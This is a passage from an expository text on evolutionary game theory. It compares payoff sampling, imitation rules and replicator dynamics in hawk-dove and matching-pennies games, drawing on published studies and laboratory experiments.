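Hawk can keep 80 percent of the population only if it wins 80 percent of the tests, which requires an expected lead of about 0.84 standard deviations. As the sample size k grows, the standard deviation and the required lead shrink only in proportion to 1/√k. The solution is x = 0.74 at k = 100. It comes within five percentage points of 0.8 at about k = 130, within two at about 1,000 and within one at about 4,200. The approximation is accurate even for quite small samples, giving 0.625 at k = 3, where the exact value is 0.620.

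The quantile z(x) is zero at x = 1/2, so the leading term of the gap is zero when g = 1/2. The whole gap is then zero too, at every k. At x = 1/2, swapping hawks and doves among the sampled opponents turns each win for hawk into an equally likely win for dove, so hawk wins exactly half the tests. When g is below 1/2, z is negative and the population has too many hawks. With g = 0.2 and k = 100, it rests at about 24 percent hawks.

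The number of payoffs needed also depends on how much payoffs vary, which the replicator equation does not include. The bonus of 1.5 for anyone who meets a hawk leaves the equal-payoff point at 0.8 but brings each strategy's two possible payoffs closer together. The population needs about 625 payoffs per strategy to come within one point of 0.8 with the bonus, compared with 4,200 without it.

### The two imitation rules

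Under the imitate-if-better rule, the share of hawks stays constant when hawk wins half of its comparisons with dove, whatever that share is. A normal difference with mean zero is positive half the time, so the square-root term disappears. The remaining discrepancy comes from the lopsided distribution of payoffs. When 80 percent of opponents are hawks, a hawk usually earns 0 and occasionally 1.8, and an average of such payoffs falls below its expected value slightly more often than above it. Hawk therefore wins 47 percent of comparisons with ten payoffs on each side and 49.3 percent with 100, counting ties as half a win.

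This lopsidedness fades in proportion to 1/√k. The payoff lead that offsets it shrinks by a further factor of 1/√k, because larger samples make smaller leads count. The gap is therefore of order 1/k:

g − x ≈ (2g − 1)(1 + 3g + 3g²) / (6(1 + 2g + 2g²) k),

which is 0.137/k at g = 0.8. With 100 payoffs the gap is 0.0014, about forty times smaller than under payoff sampling. The formula smooths over the jumps that small samples produce, so individual values scatter around it until k reaches a few dozen.

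Under proportional imitation, the mean dynamic has the same resting points for every k, so expected payoffs balance at the mixture whatever the sample size. A larger sample only reduces needless switching. In a population of 1,000 at the mixture, the number switching each way falls from 26 per unit of time at k = 1 to about 3 at k = 100.

### What the limit guarantees

Osborne and Rubinstein proved that if the resting points of payoff sampling approach some state as k grows, that state is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise some strategy in use would have a lower expected payoff than another, and its probability of winning the test would fall to zero. The hawk-dove game has only one symmetric equilibrium, so its resting points must approach x = g, but the theorem does not establish how fast.

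Not every equilibrium is a limit as k grows. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, a safe strategy always pays 1. Two risky strategies each pay 1 against the safe one, 0 against themselves and 2 against each other. Any state in which the risky strategies have equal shares is an equilibrium, including the one where everybody plays safe. But with large samples, each risky strategy beats the safe payoff about half the time, independently of the other. Learners choose the safe strategy only when both fall short, so it ends up with about a quarter of the population and each risky strategy with about three eighths, however large k becomes.

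Better information can also leave everyone worse off. In the hawk-dove game, the average payoff falls from 0.75 at k = 1 to 0.45 at k = 100. Osborne and Rubinstein give a more extreme example with two strategies, A and B. Anyone who meets an A player earns 0, while meeting a B player earns an A player 2 and a B player 1. At k = 1, 59 percent choose A and the average payoff is 0.66. As k grows, the share choosing A approaches 100 percent and the average payoff approaches 0.

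### Samples that follow popularity

Equal numbers of trials make sense for people who experiment on purpose, but someone who asks friends about their phones hears more about the popular brand. Danenberg and Spiegler (2022), in *Representative Sampling Equilibrium*, model this by dividing n observations among the options in proportion to their shares of users.

In their basic model, one option is better for everyone. People settle on it as the sample size n grows, but very slowly, because the fewer people choose the worse option, the fewer observations of it others see and the noisier their estimates of its quality. For example, if the options differ by one standard deviation of a single observation and n is 100, about three people in ten million would choose the worse option after seeing 50 observations of each, but their formula gives 3.4 percent with representative samples, in which each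 option appears in proportion to its popularity.

In the hawk-dove game at g = 0.8, the same kind of sampling helps slightly, because hawk is the more popular strategy and so gets more observations, and its payoffs are also more variable. With 200 observations in total, the normal approximation gives a hawk share of 0.747, compared with 0.744 when each strategy gets 100.

### Noisy choices on top of small samples

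Minoru Osawa's *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* studies action samplers who also choose imprecisely. Each learner picks a strategy with probability proportional to exp(u/η), where u, the inferred payoff, is what the strategy would have earned on average against the k sampled opponents, and η measures the noise in the choice. With two strategies, this is the Fermi curve with s = 1/η. A sampling logit equilibrium is a population state that stays the same when everyone chooses this way.

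When k is large compared with 1/η², the population behaves almost as if its members knew the true shares but were playing a slightly different game, which Osawa calls the virtual game. This game adds a premium to the payoffs of strategies whose inferred payoffs vary more relative to the others. The premium arises because a strategy's weight is an exponential function of its inferred payoff, and exponential functions curve upwards. If η = 1 and sampling error is equally likely to raise or lower a strategy's inferred payoff by 1, the average inferred payoff is unchanged, but the strategy's weight is multiplied by 2.72 or 0.37, which is 1.54 on average. A further premium appears only when payoffs are curved functions of the population shares, as on a congested road, so it is absent from games between randomly matched pairs, such as hawk-dove.

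With two strategies, the net premium always goes to the one with the lower expected payoff. In the hawk-dove game with g = 0.8, it therefore favours doves when hawks are below 80 percent. This effect is small compared with that of noise in the choices. With η = 0.1, learners who know the exact share of hawks settle at 71.0 percent hawks. Sampling 100 opponents lowers this to 70.8 percent, and sampling ten lowers it to 68.8 percent. Larger samples can't bring this population to 80 percent, because they remove only the part of the gap that comes from sampling.

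The population converges to the equal-payoff point as samples grow if choices also become more precise. Osawa lets η fall in proportion to 1/√k and shows that the remaining gap is then also of order 1/√k. When sampling error dominates, the gap in the hawk-dove game is √(g(1 − g)) z(g)/√k, or 0.34/√k at g = 0.8, compared with 0.66/√k for payoff sampling. Payoff samplers face about twice the noise because they test hawk and dove on different opponents, whereas action samplers judge both against the same ones.

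Osawa's results on equilibrium selection concern small samples. In a game where it pays to do what others do, a strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better choice when half the population uses each strategy. The game has a single sampling logit equilibrium at every noise level, reached from every starting point, if and only if the risk-dominant strategy becomes worthwhile once a share of 1/k or less of the population uses it, where k is the sample size. In that case, the whole population adopts the risk-dominant strategy as the noise disappears.

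In the joint project, joining is the better choice when more than 30 percent join. With k = 1, 2 or 3, a single joiner in the sample is enough to make joining look better. Because choices are noisy, a few people always join, so joining spreads. With k = 4, one joiner is not enough, and when there is little noise, the population can end up with nearly everyone or almost no one joining, depending on where it starts.

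The strategy selected in this way isn't always the one that pays best. In Sigmund's game where a mismatched A player loses 100, people earn most if everyone plays A, but B is risk-dominant and becomes the better choice once 2 percent of the population uses it. By Osawa's condition, learners who observe up to 51 opponents all end up playing B as the noise vanishes.

### Why samples might stay small

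Osawa takes k as given, as most of this literature does. One might object that people remember past payoffs, so someone who plays hawk-dove every day builds up a large sample, and small values of k describe only their first weeks of play.

In Osborne and Rubinstein's account, people sample only when they enter the population, like the newcomer choosing a route to work. After that, they learn only about the strategy they chose, so a hawk keeps seeing what hawks earn but learns nothing new about doves.

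Learners also have reasons to keep trials few. In their work on the prisoner's dilemma, Arigapudi and colleagues argue that laboratory subjects probably try each action only two or three times, because longer testing means more rounds with the worse action and more mental effort. In the hawk-dove game, suppose the rest of the population uses k = 3, so that 62 percent are hawks and a hawk earns on average 0.18 more per encounter than a dove. A newcomer who tries each strategy 100 times loses 18 in payoffs during the dove trials, compared with 0.54 for one who tries each three times, but then chooses hawk 97 percent of the time instead of 62 percent. The extra testing raises the newcomer's expected total payoff only if there are more than about 270 encounters, including the trials.

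People also gain less from careful testing as others test more. If everyone used k = 100, the 26 percent who chose dove would each lose 0.056 per encounter, an average loss of 0.014 across the population. Few people would run thousands of trials to avoid such a small loss.

Old observations can also mislead. If the share of hawks has risen steadily from 50 to 90 percent over a learner's lifetime, the average is 70 percent. Hawk then looks better by 0.1 over the learner's full record, although dove is now better by 0.1. A short, recent sample would be noisier but less biased.

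According to *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021), payoff sampling best fit a set of laboratory games with two actions per player when the sample was six payoffs per action. With that sample size (k = 6) and g = 0.8, payoff samplers would settle at 64 percent hawks.

### Learners who keep a running average

Unlimited memory doesn't guarantee balance either. In *Equilibria in large games with continuous procedures*, Rustichini (2003) finds that populations whose members use simple procedures of this kind have equilibria that differ from Nash equilibria, even when players use the observations from every period. In one of his procedures, as Arigapudi and colleagues describe it, a player tries each action once and then always plays the action with the highest average payoff so far.

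In the hawk-dove game, this rule can't produce a majority of hawks, whatever the value of g. A learner who tries hawk once and meets another hawk has a hawk average of 0, and never tries hawk again because every dove payoff is positive. If the population is at rest with a share x of hawks, a share x of newcomers start this way and become permanent doves. Apart from the brief initial trials, hawks can therefore make up at most 1 − x of the population, so x is at most one half.

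The mistake persists because the learner sees only one hawk payoff. A learner who kept trying both strategies occasionally would correct it, provided that the population's behaviour stayed roughly constant.

### Learners who choose their sample size

Gonçalves (2022), in *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium*, lets players decide how much to sample. Players know the payoff table but not how others behave. They start with a prior belief about how often opponents play each action, observe opponents' actions one at a time, and stop when another observation is no longer worth its cost. They then choose the best action given their beliefs.

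The sample size therefore varies from person to person, even when everyone faces the same costs. Someone whose early observations all point the same way may stop soon, while someone with mixed evidence keeps going. Gonçalves shows that, in two-action games with a standard family of priors, people who take longer to decide are closer to indifferent when they stop. Scaling up all payoffs by the same factor makes people sample more, because mistakes then lose them more payoff, whereas under a rule with a fixed k the sample size would not change.

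As the cost of sampling goes to zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Gonçalves also shows that the equilibria are the resting points of a process in which short-lived players sample records of past play, and that this process converges from every starting point in a broad class of two-player, two-action games. Play can therefore converge even if each player learns little, as long as the records remain and are easy to consult.

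Even when payoffs are easy to sample, learners don't settle on Nash equilibria that use a weakly dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In the contract game, where two people earn 1 each only if both sign, nobody signing is such an equilibrium. A player who thinks it even slightly possible that others will sign will also sign, so the population can't settle there.

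## Do learners settle at a mixture or keep circling it?

Play may not settle at a mixture even when the mixture is a resting point of the learning process. In matching pennies, the replicator equation has its resting point at the equilibrium mixture, where each side shows heads half the time, but the two populations circle that point forever in closed loops. The equation assumes that shares change continuously and respond to average payoffs. People revise in rounds and respond to sampled payoffs, and either difference can turn a closed loop into a spiral.

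### Matching pennies played in rounds

In Hofbauer and Schlag (2000), in *Sophisticated Imitation in Cyclic Games*, two large populations meet at random to play a game such as matching pennies. Between rounds, some people observe a finite sample of others in their own population and may copy one of them. Suppose that a share λ of each population revises per round, that a win pays 1 and a loss −1, and that revisers observe one person and use proportional imitation. If x is the share of matchers who show heads and y the share of mismatchers who do, then

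next x = x + λ x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

next y = y + λ y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

This is the replicator equation taken in steps. Each step moves in a straight line along the loop's current direction, but the loop curves inwards, so the step ends slightly outside it. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + λ²/4) per round, where λ is the share of people who revise in each round. If 10 percent revise, one trip around takes about 126 rounds and leaves the populations 17 percent further from equilibrium. If 1 percent revise, a trip takes about 1,260 rounds and adds 1.6 percent. The populations still move outwards when revision is slower, but they take longer to do so. The quantity H = x(1 − x) · y(1 − y), which stays constant under the replicator equation, falls in every round from every mixed start except the equilibrium, so the populations end up swinging close to the edges.

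### What a second observation adds

Hofbauer and Schlag find a rule that keeps play near the equilibrium when people observe more than one person. It builds on copying someone with a probability proportional to their payoff, which Ania (2000), in *Learning by Imitation when Playing the Field*, calls proportional observation. A reviser observes up to k people in turn, applying proportional observation to each until they copy someone. If they copy none of the k, they keep their own strategy.

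Let c be the average probability of copying, taken over everyone a reviser might observe. A reviser looks at a second person with probability 1 − c, at a third with probability (1 − c)², and so on, so the average number of people they look at is

M = 1 + (1 − c) + … + (1 − c)^(k − 1).

The share of strategy i then changes by

λ M xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)/R

per round, where R is again the highest possible payoff minus the lowest. With k = 1, M is 1 and the equation is the one above. With more observations, M depends on how well the population is doing. In matching pennies, a reviser copies every winner and no loser, so c is the share of the population that has just won. With k = 2, M is 2 minus that share. If matchers win 60 percent of encounters, M is 1.4 for matchers and 1.6 for mismatchers, so the losing side learns faster.

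That difference is enough to pull play inwards. Suppose most people on both sides show heads. Matchers are winning, so their share of heads moves further from one half. Mismatchers are losing and switching to tails, so their share of heads moves back towards one half. Throughout the loop, the winning side moves away from an even split and the losing side moves towards it. These movements cancel when both sides learn equally fast, leaving H constant apart from the outward error of each step, but H rises when the losing side learns faster.

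The inward pull is proportional to λ and the outward error to λ². As the populations approach the equilibrium, the pull weakens much faster than the error, so close to the equilibrium the error is always larger. The populations therefore settle into a loop whose size depends on λ. For small λ and k = 2, each share strays from one half by about √(1.125 λ). The table gives the range over which the share of heads swings.

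| People observed (k) | 1 percent revise per round | 0.1 percent revise per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | spirals out to the edge | spirals out to the edge |
| 2 | 39 to 61 percent | 47 to 53 percent |
| 3 | 41 to 59 percent | 47 to 53 percent |
| Very many | 43 to 57 percent | 48 to 52 percent |

Going from one observation to two matters far more than adding any later observation, but no number of observations stops the cycling. An earlier version of the paper, Hofbauer and Schlag (1998), states that when few individuals receive information, long-run play is close to the Nash equilibrium if and only if the sample contains more than one observation.

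Schlag (1996), in *Which one should I imitate?*, derives the same equation for k = 2 from a variant of proportional imitation. Under this rule, the probability of copying a better earner is up to twice as high if the other person observed did badly. In matching pennies, a winner keeps the same action, and a loser copies a winner if either of the two people observed has won. More people switch under sequential observation, but the shares follow the same path.

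As k grows, M approaches 1/c, and the equation becomes a stepwise form of Maynard Smith's version of the replicator equation. In continuous time, solutions of Maynard Smith's version spiral in to the mixture, so the remaining loop in the last row of the table comes entirely from revising in rounds.

Even rules that are improving in Schlag's sense can't raise both populations' payoffs at once here, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

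### Rounds in a single population

Learners settle more easily in the one-population hawk-dove game, because an excess of hawks lowers the hawks' own payoff. With g = 0.8, proportional imitators approach 80 percent hawks without overshooting, even if everybody revises in every round. Near that mixture, the gap shrinks by about 9 percent per round.

People who sample payoffs can overshoot the mixture, and larger samples make this more likely even though they give better information. With two trials of each strategy, the population settles at its mixture whatever share of people, λ, revise in each round. With 100 trials, revisers respond so strongly to a change in the share of hawks that the population can fail to settle. If more than 44 percent of people revise in the same round, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, and the population jumps back and forth across the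 mixture.

Alós-Ferrer (2000), in *Finite Population Dynamics and Mixed Equilibria*, examines the same problem in a finite population where each person plays everyone else and revisers copy the strategy that earned most. With 100 people and g = 0.8, the two strategies earn the same when there are 81 hawks, because nobody plays against themselves and so a hawk meets one hawk fewer than a dove does. If one person revises at a time, the number of hawks soon reaches 80, 81 or 82 and stays in that range. If instead each person revises with probability one half in every round, a population with 72 hawks goes to about 86, then about 43, then back to about 72. Eventually all the doves may switch in the same round, and the population then stays all hawks because there are no doves left to copy.

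*On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, by Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, compares three discrete-time rules that all approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink: a biological model, proportional imitation, and exponential weights, in which players choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its accumulated payoff. With larger steps, the rules can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two strategies. Proportional imitation can't take very large steps, because the probability of copying can't exceed 1. Exponential weights has no such limit, and in the hawk-dove game with g = 0.8, the mixture becomes unstable under this rule when the step size exceeds 12.5.

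### One person adjusting their own odds

So far, chance has mostly averaged out over a large population, but there is no population to average over when a single pair of players meet repeatedly and adjust their own probabilities. The economist John Cross proposed a rule for such players in 1973. After each round, a player raises the probability of the action they just took by a fraction u of its distance from 1, where u is the payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent or what the other action would have earned.

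Let p be the probability of heads. With probability p the player shows heads, and p rises by u_H(1 − p), where u_H is the payoff. With probability 1 − p the player shows tails, and p falls by u_T p. The average change is

p(1 − p)(u_H − u_T),

which is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. As Cabrales (2000), in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, reports, Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that Cross's model has the replicator equation as its limit in continuous time.

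The limit does not show how play ends. Suppose every payoff is positive, including the payoff for losing. Each time a player repeats an action, the probability of doing anything else shrinks by at least a fixed percentage. The chance that the player repeats it forever is therefore positive, and it is bounded away from zero for whichever action the player currently favours. Both players get this chance again and again, so with probability one they eventually lock into a pair of pure actions. In matching pennies, no such pair is an equilibrium. One player loses every round but keeps making the same choice, because even a loss reinforces it slightly and the player has stopped trying the alternative.

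How soon the players drift to a corner depends on the size of the steps. If a win moves the probability 3 percent of the way to certainty and a loss moves it 1 percent, a small loop of the replicator equation takes about 630 rounds, over which luck alone adds a standard deviation of roughly 0.28 to each player's probability. Few pairs would complete even one recognisable loop. With steps a hundred times smaller, a loop takes 63,000 rounds and luck adds only about 0.03, so the players follow the equation for several loops before they reach a corner.

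Posch (1994), in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm*, studies two-player games in which each player has two actions and observes only their own actions and payoffs. If the game has at least one strict equilibrium, play converges to a pair of pure actions. The hawk-dove game has strict equilibria, so a buyer and a seller playing it do not converge to the mixture.

### Learning from batches of the opponent's moves

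Players can avoid locking in if old experience fades. Suppose each player in matching pennies keeps a score for heads relative to tails. Between updates, each player watches a batch of B moves by the opponent and calculates how much more heads would have earned than tails, on average, against that batch. The player then keeps 99 percent of the old score, adds one tenth of this advantage, and shows heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−score)).

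If batches are infinitely large, each player sees the opponent's exact probability, and fading memory turns the closed loops of the replicator equation into an inward spiral. Small disturbances shrink by half about every 139 updates, during which the players go around the equilibrium a little more than twice. Both end up showing heads exactly half the time.

Finite batches don't change the players' average motion near the equilibrium, but they keep the players from settling there. A batch of 100 moves contains 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5. This error shifts a player's probability by only half a percentage point at a time, but each shift fades slowly, so the shifts accumulate. Their variances add up to about 100 times that of a single shift, which gives each player's probability a standard deviation of about five percentage points around one half.

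Sampling errors keep pushing the players into new loops around the equilibrium, so they continue to oscillate with a period of about 62 updates. The amplitude is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so the standard deviation is 1.6 points for batches of 1,000 and 0.5 points for batches of 10,000. Averaging many such pairs of players would hide the cycle, because the pairs would be at different points in their loops. In the one-population hawk-dove game, similar errors make the share of hawks wander around its resting point without cycling, because the game doesn't have two sides that keep adjusting to each other.

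### Noise in observed payoffs

*On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) studies players who keep a running total of the payoffs to every action, with a random error in each observation, and choose actions with higher totals more often. The leading example is exponential weights, which follows the replicator equation when there are no errors.

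They prove that strict equilibria remain stable and attracting however large the errors are, and that dominated strategies still die out. This is because a steady payoff advantage grows in proportion to time, while errors that are as often positive as negative add up only in proportion to the square root of time. Suppose a buyer nearly always plays hawk and a seller nearly always plays dove, with g = 0.8. Dove then earns the seller 0.2 more than hawk per unit of time. If the error in this comparison has a standard deviation of 2 over one unit of time, then after 100 units dove's accumulated lead is 20 and the accumulated error is typically also about 20. After 10,000 units the lead is 2,000 and the error about 200. Early bad luck can still drive the pair away from this equilibrium, but if they start close enough, they stay near it with high probability.

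At a mixed equilibrium, by contrast, the actions in use have no payoff lead over each other to outweigh the accumulated errors, so the players' probabilities wander. In two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the time average of play still converges to the equilibrium at any noise level, provided that players give their accumulated scores less and less weight. For example, a player who shows heads 90 percent of the time in some periods and 10 percent in others can stay far from the equilibrium mixture and still average one half.

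The same declining weight ensures that players have no regret, meaning that their average payoff ends up no lower than the best single action would have earned them. But it makes convergence to a strict equilibrium slower than a large constant weight would. A player who doesn't know which kind of game they are in therefore has to compromise between the two.

### Which mixtures can hold

Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, cover a wide family of such learners, including some who see only the payoffs of the actions they took. A single state is stable and attracting exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, as under the two-population replicator equation. Beyond single states, they ask which sets of strategies the learners' play converges to.

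Learners settle into sets of pure strategies that are closed under better replies. A set containing some pure strategies for each player is closed under better replies if a player loses by moving to any strategy outside it, whatever mixture of strategies in the set the others are using. Suppose both players in matching pennies get a third option, keeping the coin in their pocket, which loses them 3. Heads and tails together form a closed set, so learners give up the third option. With exponential weights, the probability of using it shrinks by at least a roughly constant factor per round. The theorem doesn't determine where play goes within the set, and in matching pennies it can circle.

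*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) studies uniform stability, a weaker property than attraction. It keeps play from drifting away from a mixed equilibrium under a broad class of learning rules, even if play doesn't converge by itself. The paper relates this property to the part of each player's payoff that their own choice affects, which is their payoff minus what they would have earned by sticking to their equilibrium mixture. If the equilibrium is uniformly stable throughout its neighbourhood, no nearby joint change raises this part for every player.

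Both two-population examples fit. In the hawk-dove game, let the buyer play hawk with probability g + a and the seller with probability g + b. The remaining part of each player's payoff is −ab. If the buyer becomes more hawkish and the seller less so, a is positive and b is negative, so both gain. The mixture therefore fails the test, as expected of a saddle. In matching pennies, if the players deviate from one half by a and b, the remaining parts are 4ab and −4ab, so one can gain only if the other loses.

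So and Ma show that learners can turn this weaker stability into convergence by taking small steps. Suppose that in each round a player moves a fraction r of the way from their current mixture to a noisy best reply, given by the logit rule with noise η. In matching pennies the pair settles down if

r < 2η²/(1 + η²).

With η = 0.1, players can move at most about 2 percent of the way per round if play is to settle. For a given level of noise, play always settles if the step is small enough, and less noise brings the resting point closer to the exact equilibrium in games where the two differ. So and Ma prove that play approaches the equilibrium at a rate of order 1/√T over T rounds, more slowly than learners reach a strict equilibrium. But in the two-population hawk-dove game with g = 0.8 and η = 0.1, play doesn't settle at any step size, because the difference between buyers and sellers grows.

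The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies can become unstable when a third player is added. In a game constructed by James Jordan, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads and tails with equal probability. Under the replicator equation with payoffs of 1 and −1, small disturbances from this equilibrium grow at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites Jordan's result that fictitious play, in which each player replies to the others' average past behaviour, converges to a cycle with six sides. At every point of that cycle the three players' payoffs add up to 1, compared with 0 at the equilibrium.

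### Shocks to the payoffs themselves

When people misjudge payoffs independently, their errors largely cancel in a big population. A bad harvest or a new tax affects everyone who uses a strategy at the same time, so its effect doesn't shrink as the population grows.

Cabrales adds shocks of this kind to the replicator equation, treating payoffs as growth in the number of users. Shocks lower long-run growth even when they are zero on average. If a group grows by half in one period and shrinks by half in the next, it ends at 75 percent of its original size. For small shocks that arrive continuously, the loss is half their variance. A strategy that earns 2 on average can therefore lose out to one that always earns 1.8, which it dominates on average, if the standard deviation of its shocks is above about 0.63. Cabrales proves that dominated strategies still disappear if the shocks are small enough.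 Bravo and Mertikopoulos need no such limit on observation errors, because their players add up noisy payoffs instead of multiplying by them.

Shared shocks can also make a mixture stable where none existed. In Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, a new shock hits the payoff table in each generation. One person then copies a role model, chosen with probability proportional to exp(s × payoff), where s measures how strongly payoffs matter. For two strategies in a large population, the result is the replicator equation with an extra term. Up to a constant speed,

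dx/dt = x(1 − x)[D(x) + (½ − x) v(x)],

where D(x) is the expected payoff gap and v(x) is s times the variance of the shock to that gap.

The extra term always favours the strategy that fewer than half of the population use. When a strategy is rare, a good shock raises its chance of being copied by more than an equally large bad shock lowers it. When it is common, that chance has little room to rise, so the bad shock has the larger effect. Under a linear copying rule, good and bad shocks would cancel, just as sampling errors do under proportional imitation.

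In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperators always earn 1 less than defectors on average, a shock to cooperators with v = 4 leads the population to 25 percent cooperators from any mixed start. In the hawk-dove game with g = 0.8, a shock to all hawks with v = 1 moves the resting point from 80 to 65 percent hawks. These shocks are large. If s is 0.1, v = 1 means a standard deviation of 3.2, almost twice the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the hawk-dove game. Shocks that change every payoff equally have no effect, because they leave the difference between the two strategies' payoffs unchanged.

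Wang, Su and colleagues also find that some shocks give hawk-dove-like games two stable mixtures, and which one the population reaches depends on where it starts. In rock-paper-scissors, shocks can produce an isolated loop that attracts nearby paths. The ordinary replicator equation never has such a loop with three strategies.

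## Do people's choices look like learning from small samples?

Laboratory experimenters control both the payoffs and what players can see. What players can see matters more here, because the replicator equation and the sampling rules disagree most when players see little. Most experiments so far have let players see a lot.

### Hawk-dove with payoffs on the screen

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had students in California play hawk-dove in continuous time. A hawk earned 0 against a hawk and 15 against a dove, while a dove earned 3 against a hawk and 9 against a dove. Dividing these payoffs by 9 gives the game with g = 2/3. For this game, the replicator equation predicts 67 percent hawks in one population. In two populations, it predicts that one population becomes all hawks and the other all doves.

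Seven sessions had 12 students and one had 10. Each session lasted 20 two-minute periods. In ten periods everyone played against everyone else, and in the other ten there were two groups that played only against each other. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the students did not know which one applied. The computer gave each student a random action at the start of a period, and students could then switch as often as they liked. The screen showed the payoff table, the opponents' current choices, and the student's and opponents' payoffs. Each payoff was an average over all current opponents, so it did not depend on the luck of meeting a hawk or a dove.

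The table compares the predictions with the estimated state of play at the end of a period.

| | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks overall | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between the groups' hawk shares | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Total payoff, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

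In one population, the students came very close to the equal-payoff point within seconds. The gap of 23 points is about what chance produces when two groups of six draw from the same mixture. With this payoff table, payoff samplers who tried each action twice would have stopped at 58 percent hawks, and people who copied whoever earned more in a single encounter at 50 percent. The students showed neither bias. Most of them also specialised in one action, so the mixture came mainly from differences between students.

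In two populations, the groups moved apart but had not fully separated when the period ended. The gap was still growing by about 0.23 points per second, and at that pace it would have taken almost three more minutes to reach 100. The overall share of 58 percent happens to match the payoff-sampling prediction for two trials, but payoff sampling predicts that share in both groups, with a gap of a little over 20 points from chance alone. The observed gap was almost three times as large.

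The students didn't always choose the action with the higher payoff. In one population only about 60 percent did so at any moment, which lowered their payoffs only slightly because the two actions' payoffs were almost the same. In two populations, where the difference was larger, about 80 percent did.

The random restarts also show which group became the hawks. Under the replicator equation, it is whichever group starts with more of them. Under the broader assumption that the action with the higher payoff spreads at some unspecified speed, the starting shares determine the outcome only if one group is above two thirds hawks and the other below. The data fit the broader assumption better. When a restart put the groups on opposite sides of two thirds, in the same order as at the end of the previous period, they kept that order in 17 of 19 cases. When it reversed the order, the old one returned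 in only 9 of 20. In 11 cases, both groups started on the same side of two thirds and the previously more dovish group started with more hawks. That group ended up as the dovish one again in 10 of them.

Earlier experiments, in which everyone chose at the same time in separate rounds, gave weaker results. Oprea and colleagues describe one that Daniel Friedman published in 1996, with 10 to 16 rounds per game. Two populations playing hawk-dove stayed within two players of the mixture in 81 percent of cases and came within one player of a pure outcome in only 14 percent. Friedman also found clearer convergence when each payoff was an average over all opponents than when it came from one random opponent. These results fit learning from small samples, but two populations that were slowly separating could also look like this after so few rounds.

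### Between one population and two

Real groups often meet both their own members and outsiders. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, gave a weight κ to encounters with the other group and 1 − κ to encounters within one's own. With κ = 0 there is one population, and with κ = 1 there are two. If x and y are the shares of hawks in the two groups, the advantage of hawk over dove in the first group is

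g − (1 − κ)x − κy.

Near the mixture, a difference between the groups grows at the rate g(1 − g)(2κ − 1) under the replicator equation, so the groups return to the mixture as long as κ is below 1/2. The pure outcome lasts only if hawk has the higher payoff in the group of hawks, which requires κ > 1 − g, and dove has the higher payoff in the group of doves, which requires κ > g. With the payoffs from the California experiment, g is 2/3, so the pure outcome needs κ above 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, the equation predicts that one group consists entirely of hawks and the other is mixed, which neither extreme case allows. With κ = 0.6, a sixth of the second group should be hawks.

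The experiment ran in continuous time with κ set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Play stayed mixed where the theory predicted a mixture, and the groups separated clearly at κ = 1. But play also deviated systematically from the theory. There were fewer hawks than predicted in the mixed cases, and the groups separated less at κ = 0.8 than at κ = 1, although the theory predicts the same outcome for both. The value of κ at which groups began to split also varied from session to session.

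Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game*, attribute the shortage of hawks and the weak separation to noise in people's choices. When the equal-payoff point is above one half, someone who usually, but not always, picks the better action will play hawk less often than that point requires. Payoff sampling would also produce too few hawks here, so the shortage alone can't distinguish the two explanations. But according to Arigapudi and colleagues, the screens in these experiments displayed the exact current payoff of each action, so sampling error can explain little of the results.

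A later study by Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) covers all symmetric games with two actions. The theory divides them into ten regions with different stable outcomes, and the laboratory tests used 48 variants. Play largely agreed with the theory, again with some systematic deviations.

### Games whose only equilibrium is a mixture

The best-known evidence for sampling comes from *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008), which compared five theories. The experiment used 864 students in Bonn and 12 two-player games with two actions per player. As in matching pennies, each game's only equilibrium was in mixed strategies. The students were split into 108 groups, each with four students as player 1 and four as player 2. Each group played one game for 200 rounds in random pairs. Players knew the payoff table, and after each round they learned their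 opponent's choice and payoff.

In the first game, player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

In equilibrium, player 1 chooses up 1 time in 11 (9.1 percent) and player 2 chooses left 10 times in 11 (90.9 percent). People in the role of player 1 came close, choosing up 7.9 percent of the time, but people in the role of player 2 chose left only 69 percent of the time.

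Action sampling explains why. For player 2, left is the better choice only if up is rarer than 1 in 11. A player who remembers seven opponents, one of whom chose up, estimates the frequency of up at 1 in 7 and chooses right. Only a sample of seven downs leads to left, and when up is played 5.7 percent of the time, the probability of such a sample is 0.943⁷, or 66 percent. Payoff sampling works similarly, because one lucky payoff of 18 makes right look better than left.

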